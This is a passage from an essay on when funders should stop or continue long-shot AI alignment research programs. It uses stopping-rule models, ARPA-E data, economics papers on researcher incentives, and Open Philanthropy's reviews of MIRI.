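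| End of 2030 | An AI developer tests a method based on the theory on one of its own systems | Plan a larger program | End the program |

Someone who expects a 2030 deadline would have to set these dates earlier or not start. A funder can also put a single condition in a grant, as Open Philanthropy did when it stated a condition for renewing its support for MIRI.

### What a failed review shows

Suppose p is 10% at the time of the review, and 70% of workable programs and 20% of unworkable ones would pass. Of 1,000 such programs, 100 are workable, and 70 of them pass, along with 180 of the 900 unworkable ones. Of the 250 programs that pass, 70 are workable, so passing raises a program's p to 28%. Of the 750 that fail, 30 are workable, so failing lowers it to 4%.

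If the funder closes every program after one failure, it ends 30% of the workable ones, compared with only 9% if it waits for two independent failures. A program that fails twice has about a 1.5% chance of being workable. But to wait for a second failure, the funder has to pay for another period of work by all 750 programs that failed once, and this saves only 21 workable ones.

The second chance can still be worthwhile. Suppose V is 1,000, λ is 0.1 and c is 5, as before, and two years remain before the deadline. After one fail, the coming year is worth 4 units, 1 less than the best alternative. If that year ends in an independent review, the program has about a 22% chance of passing. Passing would raise p to almost 12% and make the final year worth 6.7 units more than the alternative. The chance of that gain is worth about 1.4 units, more than the 1 unit lost.

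The calculation assumes that the reviews are independent, meaning that a workable program that fails one review is no more likely than other workable programs to fail the next, and that the same is true of unworkable programs. Real reviews are seldom independent, because the same judges may look at the same evidence, share a mistaken idea of progress, or hesitate to contradict their earlier verdict. A workable program may also fail twice for the same temporary reason, such as its best mathematician being ill.

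Suppose that half of all second reviews simply repeat the first verdict. The table compares the three cases.

| The funder closes a program after | Workable programs it ends | Unworkable programs it ends | p for a program it closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fail | 30% | 80% | 4% |
| Two independent fails | 9% | 64% | 1.5% |
| Two fails, when half of second reviews repeat the first | 19.5% | 72% | 2.9% |

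The probability of passing the second review also halves, so the second chance in the example is worth only about 0.7 units, which is now less than its cost.

At ARPA-E, a US agency that funds risky energy research, program directors rate each project green, yellow or red every quarter. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), only 7% of all quarterly ratings were red, but a project rated red had a 66% chance of being rated red again the next quarter. Much of this persistence may be deserved, because a project in serious trouble often stays in trouble. But two red ratings in a row are much weaker evidence than two independent bad verdicts. A funder can make its reviews more independent by changing the judges, testing a different result, and hiding the first verdict from the second panel.

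The choice of condition matters as much as the number of reviews. Missing a milestone is a good reason to stop only if most workable programs would reach it. Suppose that only 10% of workable programs and 1% of unworkable ones would prove some impressive theorem by the review. Proving it should raise a team's p from 10% to 53%, an excellent reason to expand the program, but failing to prove it should lower p only to 9%, which is a poor reason to close the program.

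### Do preset limits work?

People often abandon limits that they are free to change. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) studied 187,521 customers of an online brokerage that made them set a maximum loss and a maximum gain for each position they opened. They could revise both limits later. When a position was losing money, the most common response was to raise the maximum loss. After adjusting for borrowed money, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points larger than its loss limit and closed with a loss limit 5.5 points larger than its gain limit. Still, traders closed 46% of positions without revising either limit.

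Heimer and colleagues also ran experiments in which people could bet repeatedly on a fair gamble. More people started betting when they could commit to binding limits. Just as many started when the limits were non-binding, but most of them then broke the limits. A funder could make the same mistake if it trusts a stopping rule that it won't follow and so starts a program it would otherwise reject.

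The comparison with research is imperfect because the traders held their positions for a median of only 3.6 hours. A research director who moves a limit after two years has had much more time to learn something that justifies the change.

Limits seem to work better when someone else sets them. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) tested five ways to make senior executives less committed to failing new products. Better information did not help much, and neither did asking executives to write their own decision rules at launch. The most effective methods were having them commit to a predetermined rule and bringing in a new decision-maker to choose whether to stop or continue.

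A narrow miss can defeat both methods. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, asked 128 business students whether an imaginary company should continue with a failing valve that had a 23.75% market share. Of the students told that the share had to be at least 25%, 72.6% chose to continue, compared with 50.8% of those given no minimum. Among students taking over the product from someone else, the minimum raised the figure from 35.5% to 68.8%. Liang attributes the effect to the nearby target, which made the poor result look less bad. In a second study, with a minimum of 10% and a result of 9.5%, the overall difference was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance.

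These were classroom exercises, and the students had no money at stake. But alignment reviews will produce many near misses, such as an outside group successfully applying a theorem to a toy model instead of a trained system. Whoever writes the rule should decide in advance whether that counts.

Companies have tried to control such decisions with stage gates, reviews that a project must pass before it receives money for its next stage. *Stage-Gate Escalation* (Klingebiel and Esser, 2020) examined them at the phone maker Sony Ericsson. Early on, too much was uncertain to show that a project's business case was wrong. Later the evidence was better, but staff were concentrating on finishing and were less inclined to update the case. When they did revise it downward, the extra attention from the organization seemed to make cancellation less likely. Klingebiel and Esser found the same pattern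 at a second company.

A long-shot program could follow this path too. At its first review, everyone can reasonably call the evidence inconclusive. By the third review, the team may be close to finishing a book or a large proof, and the judges may let them finish without asking whether the result still matters.

### What happened at ARPA-E

ARPA-E, which Congress modeled on the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), has more power to end projects than most public research funders. Its program directors can recommend changing or ending a project at every quarterly meeting. A project rated red has missed important "go/no-go" milestones and may not recover.

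The agency seldom used this power to stop work. The National Academies report that it ended 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6%. The same chapter also gives the number of completed projects as 234, which would make the figure 11%. Of the 25 projects, 22 had a red rating in their last quarter. Some other projects recovered after several red quarters in a row and ran to the end. On average, the agency added $0.2 million to a project's budget and half a year to its schedule, so its reviews led to longer projects more often than to early endings.

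About 70% of projects had at least one change of program director, and these projects were no more or less likely to end early than the others. This fits poorly with the experiment on executives, but with only 25 early endings, a moderate effect of new decision-makers could have gone unnoticed.

*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that ARPA-E staff responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that the staff shortened or cut produced fewer short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. This suggests the staff usually chose weak projects to shorten or cut, though the disruption may also have reduced the results. Nobody knows what the 25 projects would have achieved with more time.

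This evidence suggests that regular reviews help a funder notice trouble and adjust projects, but it gives little reason to think they lead the funder to end the right ones. ARPA-E's task is also easier than an alignment funder's, because its projects usually last two or three years and have engineering targets, such as a battery's cost per kilowatt-hour, whereas a theory of agency has no comparable target.

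### How stopping rules fail

Some conditions are so vague that a team can always claim to have met them. "Substantial conceptual progress" is one, because a new definition or a new list of problems will qualify. Before adopting a condition, a director can write three imaginary progress reports, one good, one bad and one borderline, and ask two people to judge independently whether each one meets the condition. If they disagree about the bad one, she should rewrite the condition.

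Other rules fail because people move the goal after seeing the result. At least 45% of ARPA-E projects had a milestone added or deleted, and the share with any change to their milestones is probably higher, because the agency's database did not reliably record changes within a milestone. Many of the changes were sensible. A program director might lower a target that had been too ambitious, or raise the next one if a team met a target too easily. But if people can lower every target that a team misses, passing is no longer evidence that the program works. A fair compromise is to allow changes until a fixed date, perhaps six months before the review, and to show the judges both the original and the new condition.

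Researchers may also focus on passing the review instead of solving the problem. If passing requires an outsider to use one of the team's theorems, the team may prove an easy theorem that outsiders like and neglect the hard part of the problem. Suppose that such tactics raise the share of unworkable programs that pass from 20% to 50%. A pass then raises p only from 10% to 13%, and a fail lowers it only to 6%. If the threshold for closing the program is 5%, even a failed review would no longer justify closing it. One protection is to let the judges choose the test cases after the team has finished its work.

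Frequent or strict reviews make this problem worse. The National Academies cite research by Gustavo Manso, which suggests that strict termination rules suit incremental improvements, while exploring new ideas requires long time horizons and tolerance for early failure. An early review of a long shot is mainly useful for checking whether the team has stated its problem clearly, and it should rarely be able to end the program.

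A rule can also end a good program because the people who wrote it knew too little at the time. *Get fat fast* examines whether stage gates lead companies to discard projects that could have succeeded, especially when people underestimate the workload at the start. Suppose a theory team expects to reach its first milestone in two years but needs four. At the two-year review, 30% of workable programs might then pass instead of 70%, along with 10% of unworkable ones. A fail would lower p only to 8%, and a funder that closed every program after one fail would end 70% of the workable ones. The team should therefore revisit its estimates after a few months of work, before it has results to defend, and set the main review date then.

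### When to override the rule

A good test for overriding the rule is whether the people who wrote it would have written it differently if they had known what is known now. They probably would have if the team's leader was ill for a year, or if a new mathematical tool has made the main problem much easier. They already knew that research is hard and that breakthroughs come suddenly, so neither is a good reason for an override.

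The National Academies use a similar case to argue against ending every project after two consecutive red quarters, since an illness or family emergency might have caused both. Some evidence from ARPA-E also supports letting informed people overrule a score. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, found that program directors chose about half of the agency's projects despite low scores from outside reviewers. Those projects did as well on average as the rest on short-term measures. But choosing a new project is easier than ending an old one, because the person choosing has less to defend.

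New information can also justify stopping before the review date. ARIA, a British government research funder, planned to give one organization £18 million to develop machine learning for its Safeguarded AI program. Applications were due October 1 (ARIA, 2025). ARIA had already paid up to five teams to spend 3.5 months preparing proposals, according to its *Safeguarded AI*.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) recounts that program director David Dalrymple realized shortly before the deadline that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants. The last four or five leading AI models had all exceeded expectations, and Dalrymple now expected general models to gain many of the necessary abilities without a dedicated team. The chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed.

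No team had missed a milestone, so a rule that covered only the teams' results would have let the competition go ahead. Dalrymple had not realized that stopping so late was possible. A stopping rule should therefore explicitly allow the funder to end the program early if the program's value or the alternatives to it change, and should name someone who can call a review at any time.

Overrides in favor of continuing need tighter limits. Someone other than the person asking for one should decide whether to grant it. An extension should have its own condition, date and budget, and a program that fails again should not get another extension for the same reason.

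Whoever grants the override should write down the original condition, the result, and the new fact that justifies the exception. They should also record which estimate has changed (p, λ, V, c or the deadline), by how much, and who disagreed. Later analysts may need this information. ARPA-E's records, for example, list many changes to milestones but not the exact reasons for them, and the National Academies say that analysts would need those reasons to work out how the changes affected projects' ratings.

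A funder that keeps good records can eventually check how often its extensions change the verdict. In the earlier example, about 22% of programs that fail once should pass a second, independent review, so 20 extensions should lead to about four passes. If only one has, the funder is probably paying for extensions that rarely change the verdict.

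## What researchers know about progress that funders do not

People who review a research program get most of their information from the team under review. A mathematician who works on a proof for eight months and then discovers that her definition can't work will usually publish whatever she can save. Her funder reads the paper and never hears about the dead end. The team also knows which members have run out of ideas and how much of the original plan they still believe in.

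Funders know things that researchers don't. A grantmaker who reads forty applications a year can see that other teams reached similar milestones in half the time, or that a new group would use the same money better. Suppose a team correctly values its next year at 6 units, and thinks the best alternative is worth 5. If the funder has just read a proposal worth 8, the team has set c, the value of the best alternative, too low, and it can't discover this without the funder's help.

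On some questions neither side knows the answer. A funder and a team could share every record and still disagree because one expects a deadline in 2030 and the other in 2040. In the earlier table, that difference alone changed a workable two-stage program's chance of success from 19% to 77%. So a team can be more hopeful than its funder without hiding anything. To find out whether a disagreement comes from missing information, both can write down their estimates of p, λ, V, c and the deadline, exchange everything they know, and estimate again. Any differences that remain are differences of judgment.

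### Researchers who gain from continuing

Economists have mostly studied the case in which the researcher knows more. *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2001) studies this case and lists research foundations among the funders that face the problem. In its model, an investor pays for the work of a researcher who has an idea but no money. As in the stopping model, the idea may not be workable, and each failed year of work makes it look less promising. The researcher can spend the money on the idea or divert it to private ends, which in a research team might mean working on a favorite side topic.

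Success earns the researcher a reward but also ends her funding. The reward therefore has to make up for both the money she could have diverted and the future grants she loses by succeeding. In a simplified example, a year's grant costs 1 unit and success is worth 100, which she and the investor split. If the chance of success this year is 5%, her share must be at least 20 units, plus the value of her future grants. The investor can offer her at most 80, because a 5% chance of keeping the other 20 is worth 1 unit, just enough to cover the grant.

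| Chance of success this year | Least she needs, ignoring future grants | Most the investor can offer | Most her future grants can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| 2.5% | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 2% | 50 | 50 | 0 |

As the odds of success fall, the investor has to make future grants less attractive, and does so by releasing money more slowly. In this example, funding ends when the chance of success falls to 2%, although the work would be worth its cost until the chance fell to 1%. Bergemann and Hege found the same pattern in the full model, where funding slows to a trickle and then stops too early.

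If the investor can see how the researcher uses the money, both always agree about the odds of success. If the investor can't, a researcher who diverts a year's money knows that nobody has tested the idea, while the investor counts the year as a failure. The researcher then knows that the project is more promising than the investor believes. Funding stops too early in both cases, but Bergemann and Hege found, to their surprise, that results are better when the investor can't see how the money is used. An investor who sees that the money was diverted also sees that the idea is as promising as before, and so has reason to pay again. An investor who can't see this becomes more pessimistic with every payment and will stop by a certain date, so the researcher gains less by stalling. A grantmaker who works closely with a team may therefore need to set an end date that can't be renegotiated.

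In *Incentives for Experimenting Agents*, Hörner and Samuelson (2009) studied a funder who can't observe the researcher's actions or make binding promises about future funding. The more a researcher expects to receive after a failure, the more the funder must pay her to try to succeed now. The funder may delay funding to reduce this cost. In the best arrangements they found, the researcher does as much work as possible at the start, and then the relationship switches to the worst terms the two could sustain. A workable project can therefore lose support too early, even though both sides know this may happen. The result favors a generous first grant over the same sum spread across many years.

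### Researchers who know their own ability

A researcher may also know better than her funder how good she is at the work. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) models a researcher who knows whether her ability is high or low, and a funder who sees neither her ability nor her effort. The funder offers a contract for each type. A very able researcher could take the contract meant for a less able one and succeed with less effort than the funder is paying for, and the longer that contract runs, the more she gains. The funder makes this less tempting by shortening that contract, which causes less able researchers to stop too early. Able researchers still stop at the right time. If the funder could observe either ability or effort, both types would stop at the right time.

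The funder can't simply infer ability from how long a researcher wants to continue, because higher ability (λ) has opposing effects on the stopping date. In the stopping model's example, a researcher with a λ of 0.03 should stop after 7.4 years, one with a λ of 0.05 after 16.2 years, and one with a λ of 0.2 after 11.4 years.

Halac and colleagues show that when the share of able researchers rises, the funder may shorten the contract for less able researchers so much that the average chance of success falls.

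### Progress that only the team can see

Funders often ask for progress reports that they have no way to check. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, cite a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners said they had encountered false reports. They use a two-stage project to study whether uncheckable reports can still be useful. Only the researcher knows when she has finished the first stage, but everyone can see when she finishes the second. She can divert money, and a longer project gives her more chances to do so.

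If the funder threatens to fire a researcher for reporting no progress by a certain date, she will report progress whether or not she has made any. Green and Taylor's solution is a soft deadline, until which the funder guarantees support and at which it asks whether the first stage is complete. If she says yes, she gets a fairly short, fixed time to finish the whole project. If she says no, she goes on probation, and the funder may end the project at random until she reports progress.

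The short final deadline discourages lying. If each stage has a success rate of 0.4 a year and the final deadline is two years after the report, a researcher who has finished the first stage has a 55% chance of finishing the second in time. One who lied has only a 19% chance, because she has to finish both.

Green and Taylor assume that everyone knows the project can work. With perfect information the funder would never end it, so every project that ends on probation ends too early. The funder accepts this loss because the threat of termination keeps the researcher working. They also find that the funder gains by making reports slightly burdensome to submit, so a little paperwork may be useful.

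A team's choice of what to report can be informative. *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022) models a researcher who wants funding to last as long as possible and decides in advance what she will disclose. If the project looks promising, she promises only to announce its completion. If it looks doubtful, she must also promise to disclose a missed milestone to get any funding. A famous team may therefore be able to get funding with vaguer reports than an unknown one, and its funder should ask it to report on milestones too.

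### Researchers who want to succeed

The conflict described so far comes from researchers who would rather have another grant than a breakthrough. In Wu's model, the researcher wants success as soon as possible, as her funder does, but they still disagree about how to look for it. Because she alone pays for new approaches and receives only part of the value of success, she stays with each approach too long.

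In the earlier example, starting approach B after five years of failure on A was worth 10.7 units, compared with 6.0 for staying with A. If the researcher receives only 60 of the 100 units that success is worth but still bears the full cost of a new approach, B is worth 2.8 units to her and A is worth 3.6, so she stays with A. She would need to receive about two-thirds of the value of success to switch.

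Wu also considered shares that change over time. If both sides know how hard the problem is, the funder should offer the largest share for an early success, because approaches the researcher starts early keep improving the odds for years. If they don't know, repeated failure discourages her from trying anything new, and the funder may need to raise her share. The best contract can then tolerate early failure or even reward it.

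A nonprofit researcher owns no share of a solution to alignment, but this doesn't matter if she cares about preventing a catastrophe as much as her funder does, because both of them then receive the whole benefit. Her lack of a share becomes a problem if she cares mostly about credit, or if new approaches require a sacrifice that her funder doesn't notice, such as a year without publications. The funder could offer six months of salary for developing a second approach, with no paper expected at the end.

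*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) gives another reason to be patient with failure. Suppose a familiar method succeeds in half of all years. A new method is equally likely to be good, with an 80% success rate, or poor, with a 10% success rate. Its chance of success in the first year is 45%. If it succeeds, its chance in the second year rises to 72%, and if it fails, the researcher can return to the familiar method. Trying the new method first gives an average of 1.05 successes in two years, compared with 1.00 for using the familiar method twice. But a researcher who will lose her job if she fails in the first year will prefer the familiar method, because it gives her a 50% chance of keeping her job instead of 45%.

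Manso concluded that funders who want exploration should give prompt feedback and pay more to someone who fails early and succeeds later than to someone who does the reverse. The threat of closure discourages both idleness and new ideas. Ederer and Manso tested pay schemes in a laboratory, where participants looked for the best location for a lemonade stand. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80% of those whose pay tolerated early failure ended at the best location, compared with 60% on a fixed wage and 40% on ordinary performance pay. Participants in such an experiment quickly learn whether a location is good, but an alignment researcher may wait years to learn whether an idea is.

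### What it costs to admit failure

Suppose a five-person team earns a total of $1 million a year and expects three more years of funding. The team has just discovered that its central idea can't work, and nobody outside knows. If it tells the funder, the program will close at once, and with no other income in prospect, the team will lose $3 million. The team is therefore better off financially if it stays silent, unless closure comes with comparable support, such as cash or jobs at the same salary in another program.

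Most teams would lose less by reporting a dead end. If everyone could find equally good work within six months, reporting it would cost them $500,000. Good reviews also reduce what a team gains by staying silent. If outside judges have a 40% chance of noticing the dead end at each of two reviews, one after the first year and one after the second, a silent team can expect only about two more years of salary. People who care about the mission may accept still less, because they want the money to go to something that could work.

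*Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) proves that a funder can get such private information for free only if it won't use the information to intervene in a way that affects the project's outcome. A funder who wants early warning so that it can close bad programs therefore has to pay for it. The paper adds that the funder should, if possible, promise to continue some projects that it expects to lose money on. In alignment, such a promise might give a team that reports a dead end another year to try a different approach to the same problem.

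Transition money is support that a team receives if it closes its own program. Suppose one year of salary would be enough to get the team in the example to speak up. The funder would pay $1 million and save $3 million. But it would also have to pay teams that would have been honest anyway. If ten such teams close and only three of them would have stayed silent for three years, the funder spends $10 million to save $9 million. This could still be worthwhile, because the members of those three teams can move to useful work three years sooner.

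Transition money can also weaken the motive to succeed. *Why Are Bad Products So Hard to Kill?* describes this problem in companies, where a manager who gets a bonus for ending a product has less to gain from making it succeed. The company must then pay a larger bonus for success or accept that some bad products will continue. *Rewarding success and failure* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov, 2026) also finds that a funder who pays after failure has to pay more for success, but it shows that paying for both can still be the best policy. One example is when researchers know much more than the funder about a project's prospects and a workable project would probably have succeeded by the time funding ends.

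An alignment funder can't easily offer a bonus for success, so it has to keep the payment for closing modest, enough to persuade a team that has lost hope but not one that still expects to succeed. This is easier if the staff care about the work, because a hopeful team would then lose much more than its salaries by closing. A large payment may also attract applicants who never expected to succeed. The funder can discourage them by paying only after a minimum period of work and asking for a full account of what the team tried and why it failed.

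Short, renewable grants are another way to reduce what a team can lose by being honest about its progress. A team with one year of funding left has at most one year of guaranteed salary to lose. This works only if renewal is in doubt, because a team whose funder always renews has as much to lose as one with a long grant. Short grants also take up more of the team's time. If the application and final report for each grant take two months in total, a team on one-year grants spends 17% of its time on them, compared with 6% on three-year grants.

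A larger harm may be that researchers avoid difficult problems. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health, which had shorter review cycles and was less forgiving. The Hughes biologists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved into newer lines of research. The effect may be too large to be true, according to a review on the blog Nintil, which also notes that the institute funds a narrow elite. The comparison also can't separate the effect of longer grants from the effects of other differences between the two funders.

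One compromise is a three-year grant that only the team can end early, with a year's salary for the team if it does. The team can take risks without fearing the next review, and it has a reason to say so if the work is failing. But the funder could not close the program when outside circumstances change, as ARIA closed one when general AI models improved faster than expected. The funder could instead keep that power and promise the team the same year's salary if it closes the program early.

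### How well the models fit alignment nonprofits

People often join an alignment nonprofit because they want the problem solved, and many could earn more elsewhere. Funders therefore have less reason to worry about diverted money than in most of these models, where researchers care about their pay and not about success itself. *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (Guo, 2016) fits these researchers better. In its model, the researcher values success more than her funder does, so she wants to continue for longer, and only she knows how hopeful she was at the start. The funder's best policy is a limit that lets pessimistic researchers stop when they like and makes optimistic ones stop sooner than they would choose.

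As a simple example, suppose that in the stopping model λ is 0.1, c is 5, and success is worth 1,000 to the funder and 2,000 to the researcher. The funder doesn't know the researcher's starting estimate of p and sets a 16-year limit for everyone.

| Her starting p | When the funder would want her to stop, knowing her p | When she would choose to stop | When she stops under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
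| 10% | 7.5 years | 14.7 years | 14.7 years |
| 20% | 15.6 years | 22.8 years | 16 years |
| 40% | 25.4 years | 32.6 years | 16 years |

The pessimist continues about seven years longer than the funder would like, and the most optimistic researcher has to stop more than nine years too soon. Caring about the outcome therefore does not remove the conflict. Funding can end too early or too late, depending on what the researcher privately believes.

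The models fit worse when nobody can verify success, which may be the case for an alignment theory. The funder then can't pay for success, and a team that seems to have succeeded will probably get more money instead of losing its grant. Green and Taylor's protection against false reports also fails, because it relies on a final deadline when everyone can see whether the project is finished. Having an outsider test the team's result on cases the team hasn't seen can partly replace that deadline.

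Alignment researchers may also lose hope before their funders do, as MIRI's leaders did by 2020. If they keep quiet, funding lasts too long, which is the opposite of what Bergemann and Hege predict. A researcher may keep quiet to protect her salary or her colleagues' jobs, or because she thinks her doubts only reflect a bad month.

If the doubters leave quietly, the program can look better from outside as it gets worse. Suppose eight researchers privately put p at 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 8%, an average of 4%. If the four most pessimistic leave, the remaining average rises to 6.5%, even though nobody has changed their mind. A funder who asks only the current staff will conclude that the program is doing better. The funder should also ask those who left, and should ask each person separately and in confidence. Former staff can say little if they have promised to keep the research private,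 which was a difficulty with MIRI's 2017 research directions. The funder should therefore settle, before the first grant, what people may tell it after they leave.

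## How Open Philanthropy tried to judge MIRI's research

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much money to give MIRI, whose work it found especially hard to evaluate. MIRI's researchers worked outside universities on problems that did not fit any one academic field, so few people were clearly qualified to assess their work. Open Philanthropy therefore reviewed the research extensively and published an account of how it reached its decision.

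### The 2016 review

MIRI submitted five results it considered noteworthy from the previous 18 months, all from agent foundations. Four were about assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and one was about systems that reason about their own reasoning.

Open Philanthropy had four technical advisors: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them studied each of the first four results in detail. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research and how it might make AI safer. The staff and advisors then met for a day to compare their impressions.

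The academics judged how new, difficult and well argued the results were, while the advisors focused on whether the results would help make AI safe. Their assessments could differ sharply. One paper described a way for a theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks proofs, to reason about its own proofs. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an academic estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. An advisor called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but less promising than usual as safety research, because they expected advanced AI to rely mostly on rules of thumb instead of formal proofs.

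Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that agent foundations had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. It held the second conclusion tentatively because some advisors thought versions of the research could be valuable. The advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Several of the forecasts described earlier fall within that period.

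The advisors also compared the total output under review to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. A defender of MIRI replied that this would be an excellent result for a student working on AI safety without supervision, and that the reviewers had judged theorems when MIRI's real product was theory. One of the advisors answered that the reviewers had considered the theory too. For example, one academic had questioned whether the mathematical properties studied in a paper were the right ones.

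### Predictions made in advance

Before the outside reviews began, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked MIRI to predict what the reviewers would say. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, published his predictions in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016).

| Subject of the paper | Soares's chance that outside reviewers would call it good | Overall reaction |
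|---|---|---|
| A theorem prover that reasons about its own proofs | 10% | Technically impressive |
| A theory of approximation algorithms (unfinished draft) | 25% | Very mixed |
| Probabilities that respect logical relationships between claims | 20% | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| Probabilities that respect observed patterns | 8% | Nontrivial but unimpressive |

Soares correctly expected a lukewarm response, but he gave only a 10% chance of a good review to the paper that most impressed its outside reviewer. He also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One reviewer found gaps in the main proof of the last paper in the table, and MIRI published clarifications.

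MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they lacked time for long discussions with its researchers. If so, an unimpressed reaction was weak evidence against the research. Suppose the research has a 20% chance of being valuable, and that 90% of reviewers would be unimpressed by valuable research and 95% by worthless research. One unimpressed reviewer should then lower that chance only to 19%, while one impressed reviewer should raise it to 33%.

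Yudkowsky had another reason to expect weak reviews. He wrote beforehand that the techniques that eventually make AI safe will probably have very simple cores, which would seem obvious to a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem. He may be right, but trivial research also looks simple, so a team that rejects the usual signs of quality should propose another test. Beckstead had invited MIRI to suggest one, and Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to the reviews.

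### Flaws in the review

Both sides admitted that the review had problems. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what additional researchers would contribute and to avoid conflicts of interest over older work that Christiano might have helped produce. This was a sensible choice for deciding whether to expand MIRI, but it made the sample a poor guide to the best work in agent foundations.

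The fifth result was an early version of logical induction, which MIRI considered more impressive than its older work. No outside academic reviewed it, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano saw a presentation and wrote reviews.

The two papers at the bottom of the table also suffered from being reviewed separately. Soares agreed that neither was compelling alone. MIRI was interested in the apparent incompatibility between the simplest methods for respecting logic and the simplest methods for respecting patterns. Its attempts to combine the two led to logical induction.

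Soares later said he had meant his predictions as a warning that these papers contained little evidence about the quality of MIRI's work, but Open Philanthropy's staff thought he was warning them only about the outside reviewers. He also blamed himself for wasting much of Dewey's time. Dewey had asked which failures of advanced AI solving each problem would prevent, and Soares tried to answer, although MIRI did not choose its problems that way. Partway through the process, Dewey wrote down what he had understood, and Soares found many errors in it.

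Open Philanthropy was not confident that it fully understood the research either. It noted that Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. One critic, however, argued that weak research explained the result better than misunderstanding did, and that MIRI could hardly have hoped for a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with it before.

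### A small grant with a warning

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It thought one could make a case for any amount from zero to $1.5 million a year.

Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding MIRI at all had little to do with the papers. It thought its assessment might be wrong and that few other funders would support such unusual work. MIRI had also helped to define the alignment problem, brought new people into the field, and recently begun research on machine learning that might turn out better. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review. The size of the grant is therefore weak evidence of how promising Open Philanthropy thought agent foundations was.

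When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance it would renew its support after a year, but that it was unlikely to keep doing so two or three years later without a stronger case for the research. It planned to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years. To renew the grant then, it would probably need a clearer argument that agent foundations was relevant, impressive results from the machine learning work, or some other new benefit. The first two conditions could have guided the decision, but the third was so broad that almost any success might have met it.

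### Dewey's estimates

In 2017 Dewey published his own view of agent foundations. He gave it about a 20% chance of significantly helping developers build aligned AI, assuming the research reached a high level of maturity and there was relatively little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other alignment research.

His first doubt was whether the theory would apply to real systems. He knew of no case where a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix or design an AI system. AIXI, for example, did not seem to have done so, although two accomplished researchers had told him it inspired their work. Soares replied that AIXI mostly combined ideas the field already had, and that the work of Bayes, Shannon and Turing was a better example of what basic theory could do.

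Dewey also thought that promising research would have won more support from AI researchers. He knew that a lack of support could be misleading, because he believed MIRI's work on decision theory was good philosophy even though few philosophers had taken it up. But the reviewers had generally described the agent foundations papers accurately, so he doubted that poor communication explained their lack of enthusiasm.

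The drop from 20% to 10% came mainly from an alternative he called "learning to reason from humans". Developers would train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, without first needing a complete theory of reasoning. If that worked, agent foundations research would add little.

Dewey's 10% assumes that the theory matures, so the overall chance of success is lower. If the theory had a one-in-five chance of maturing before the deadline, the overall chance would be 2%. He still wanted to support some of the research, partly because other funders were likely to neglect it and partly because he respected the MIRI researchers who disagreed with him. He thought MIRI was about the right size to keep gathering evidence, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

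### One favorable review

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. This was two and a half times the previous rate and close to the amount it had rejected in 2016. Open Philanthropy made the decision largely because a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had reviewed logical induction very favorably. It had not previously found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI.

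It was reasonable for Open Philanthropy to become more hopeful, because the reviewer had studied MIRI's best result, which the outside academics had not seen in 2016, and was the kind of supporter Dewey had found surprisingly rare. It remained skeptical of the research overall but concluded that the case for the work having a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable was much more robust than before. This is consistent with funding long shots, since new evidence can raise the chance of success above the threshold for funding while failure remains likely.

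How much one review should count depends on how many experts the funder consulted. Suppose the research has a 10% chance of being valuable, and each expert has a 10% chance of being enthusiastic if it is valuable and a 3% chance if it is worthless. If the funder asks one expert and she is enthusiastic, the chance that the research is valuable should rise to 27%. If it asks ten, who judge independently, and only one is enthusiastic, the chance should rise only to 16%. Open Philanthropy did not ignore the unfavorable opinions, but a funder that publicizes the one favorable review can easily lead other donors to ignore them.

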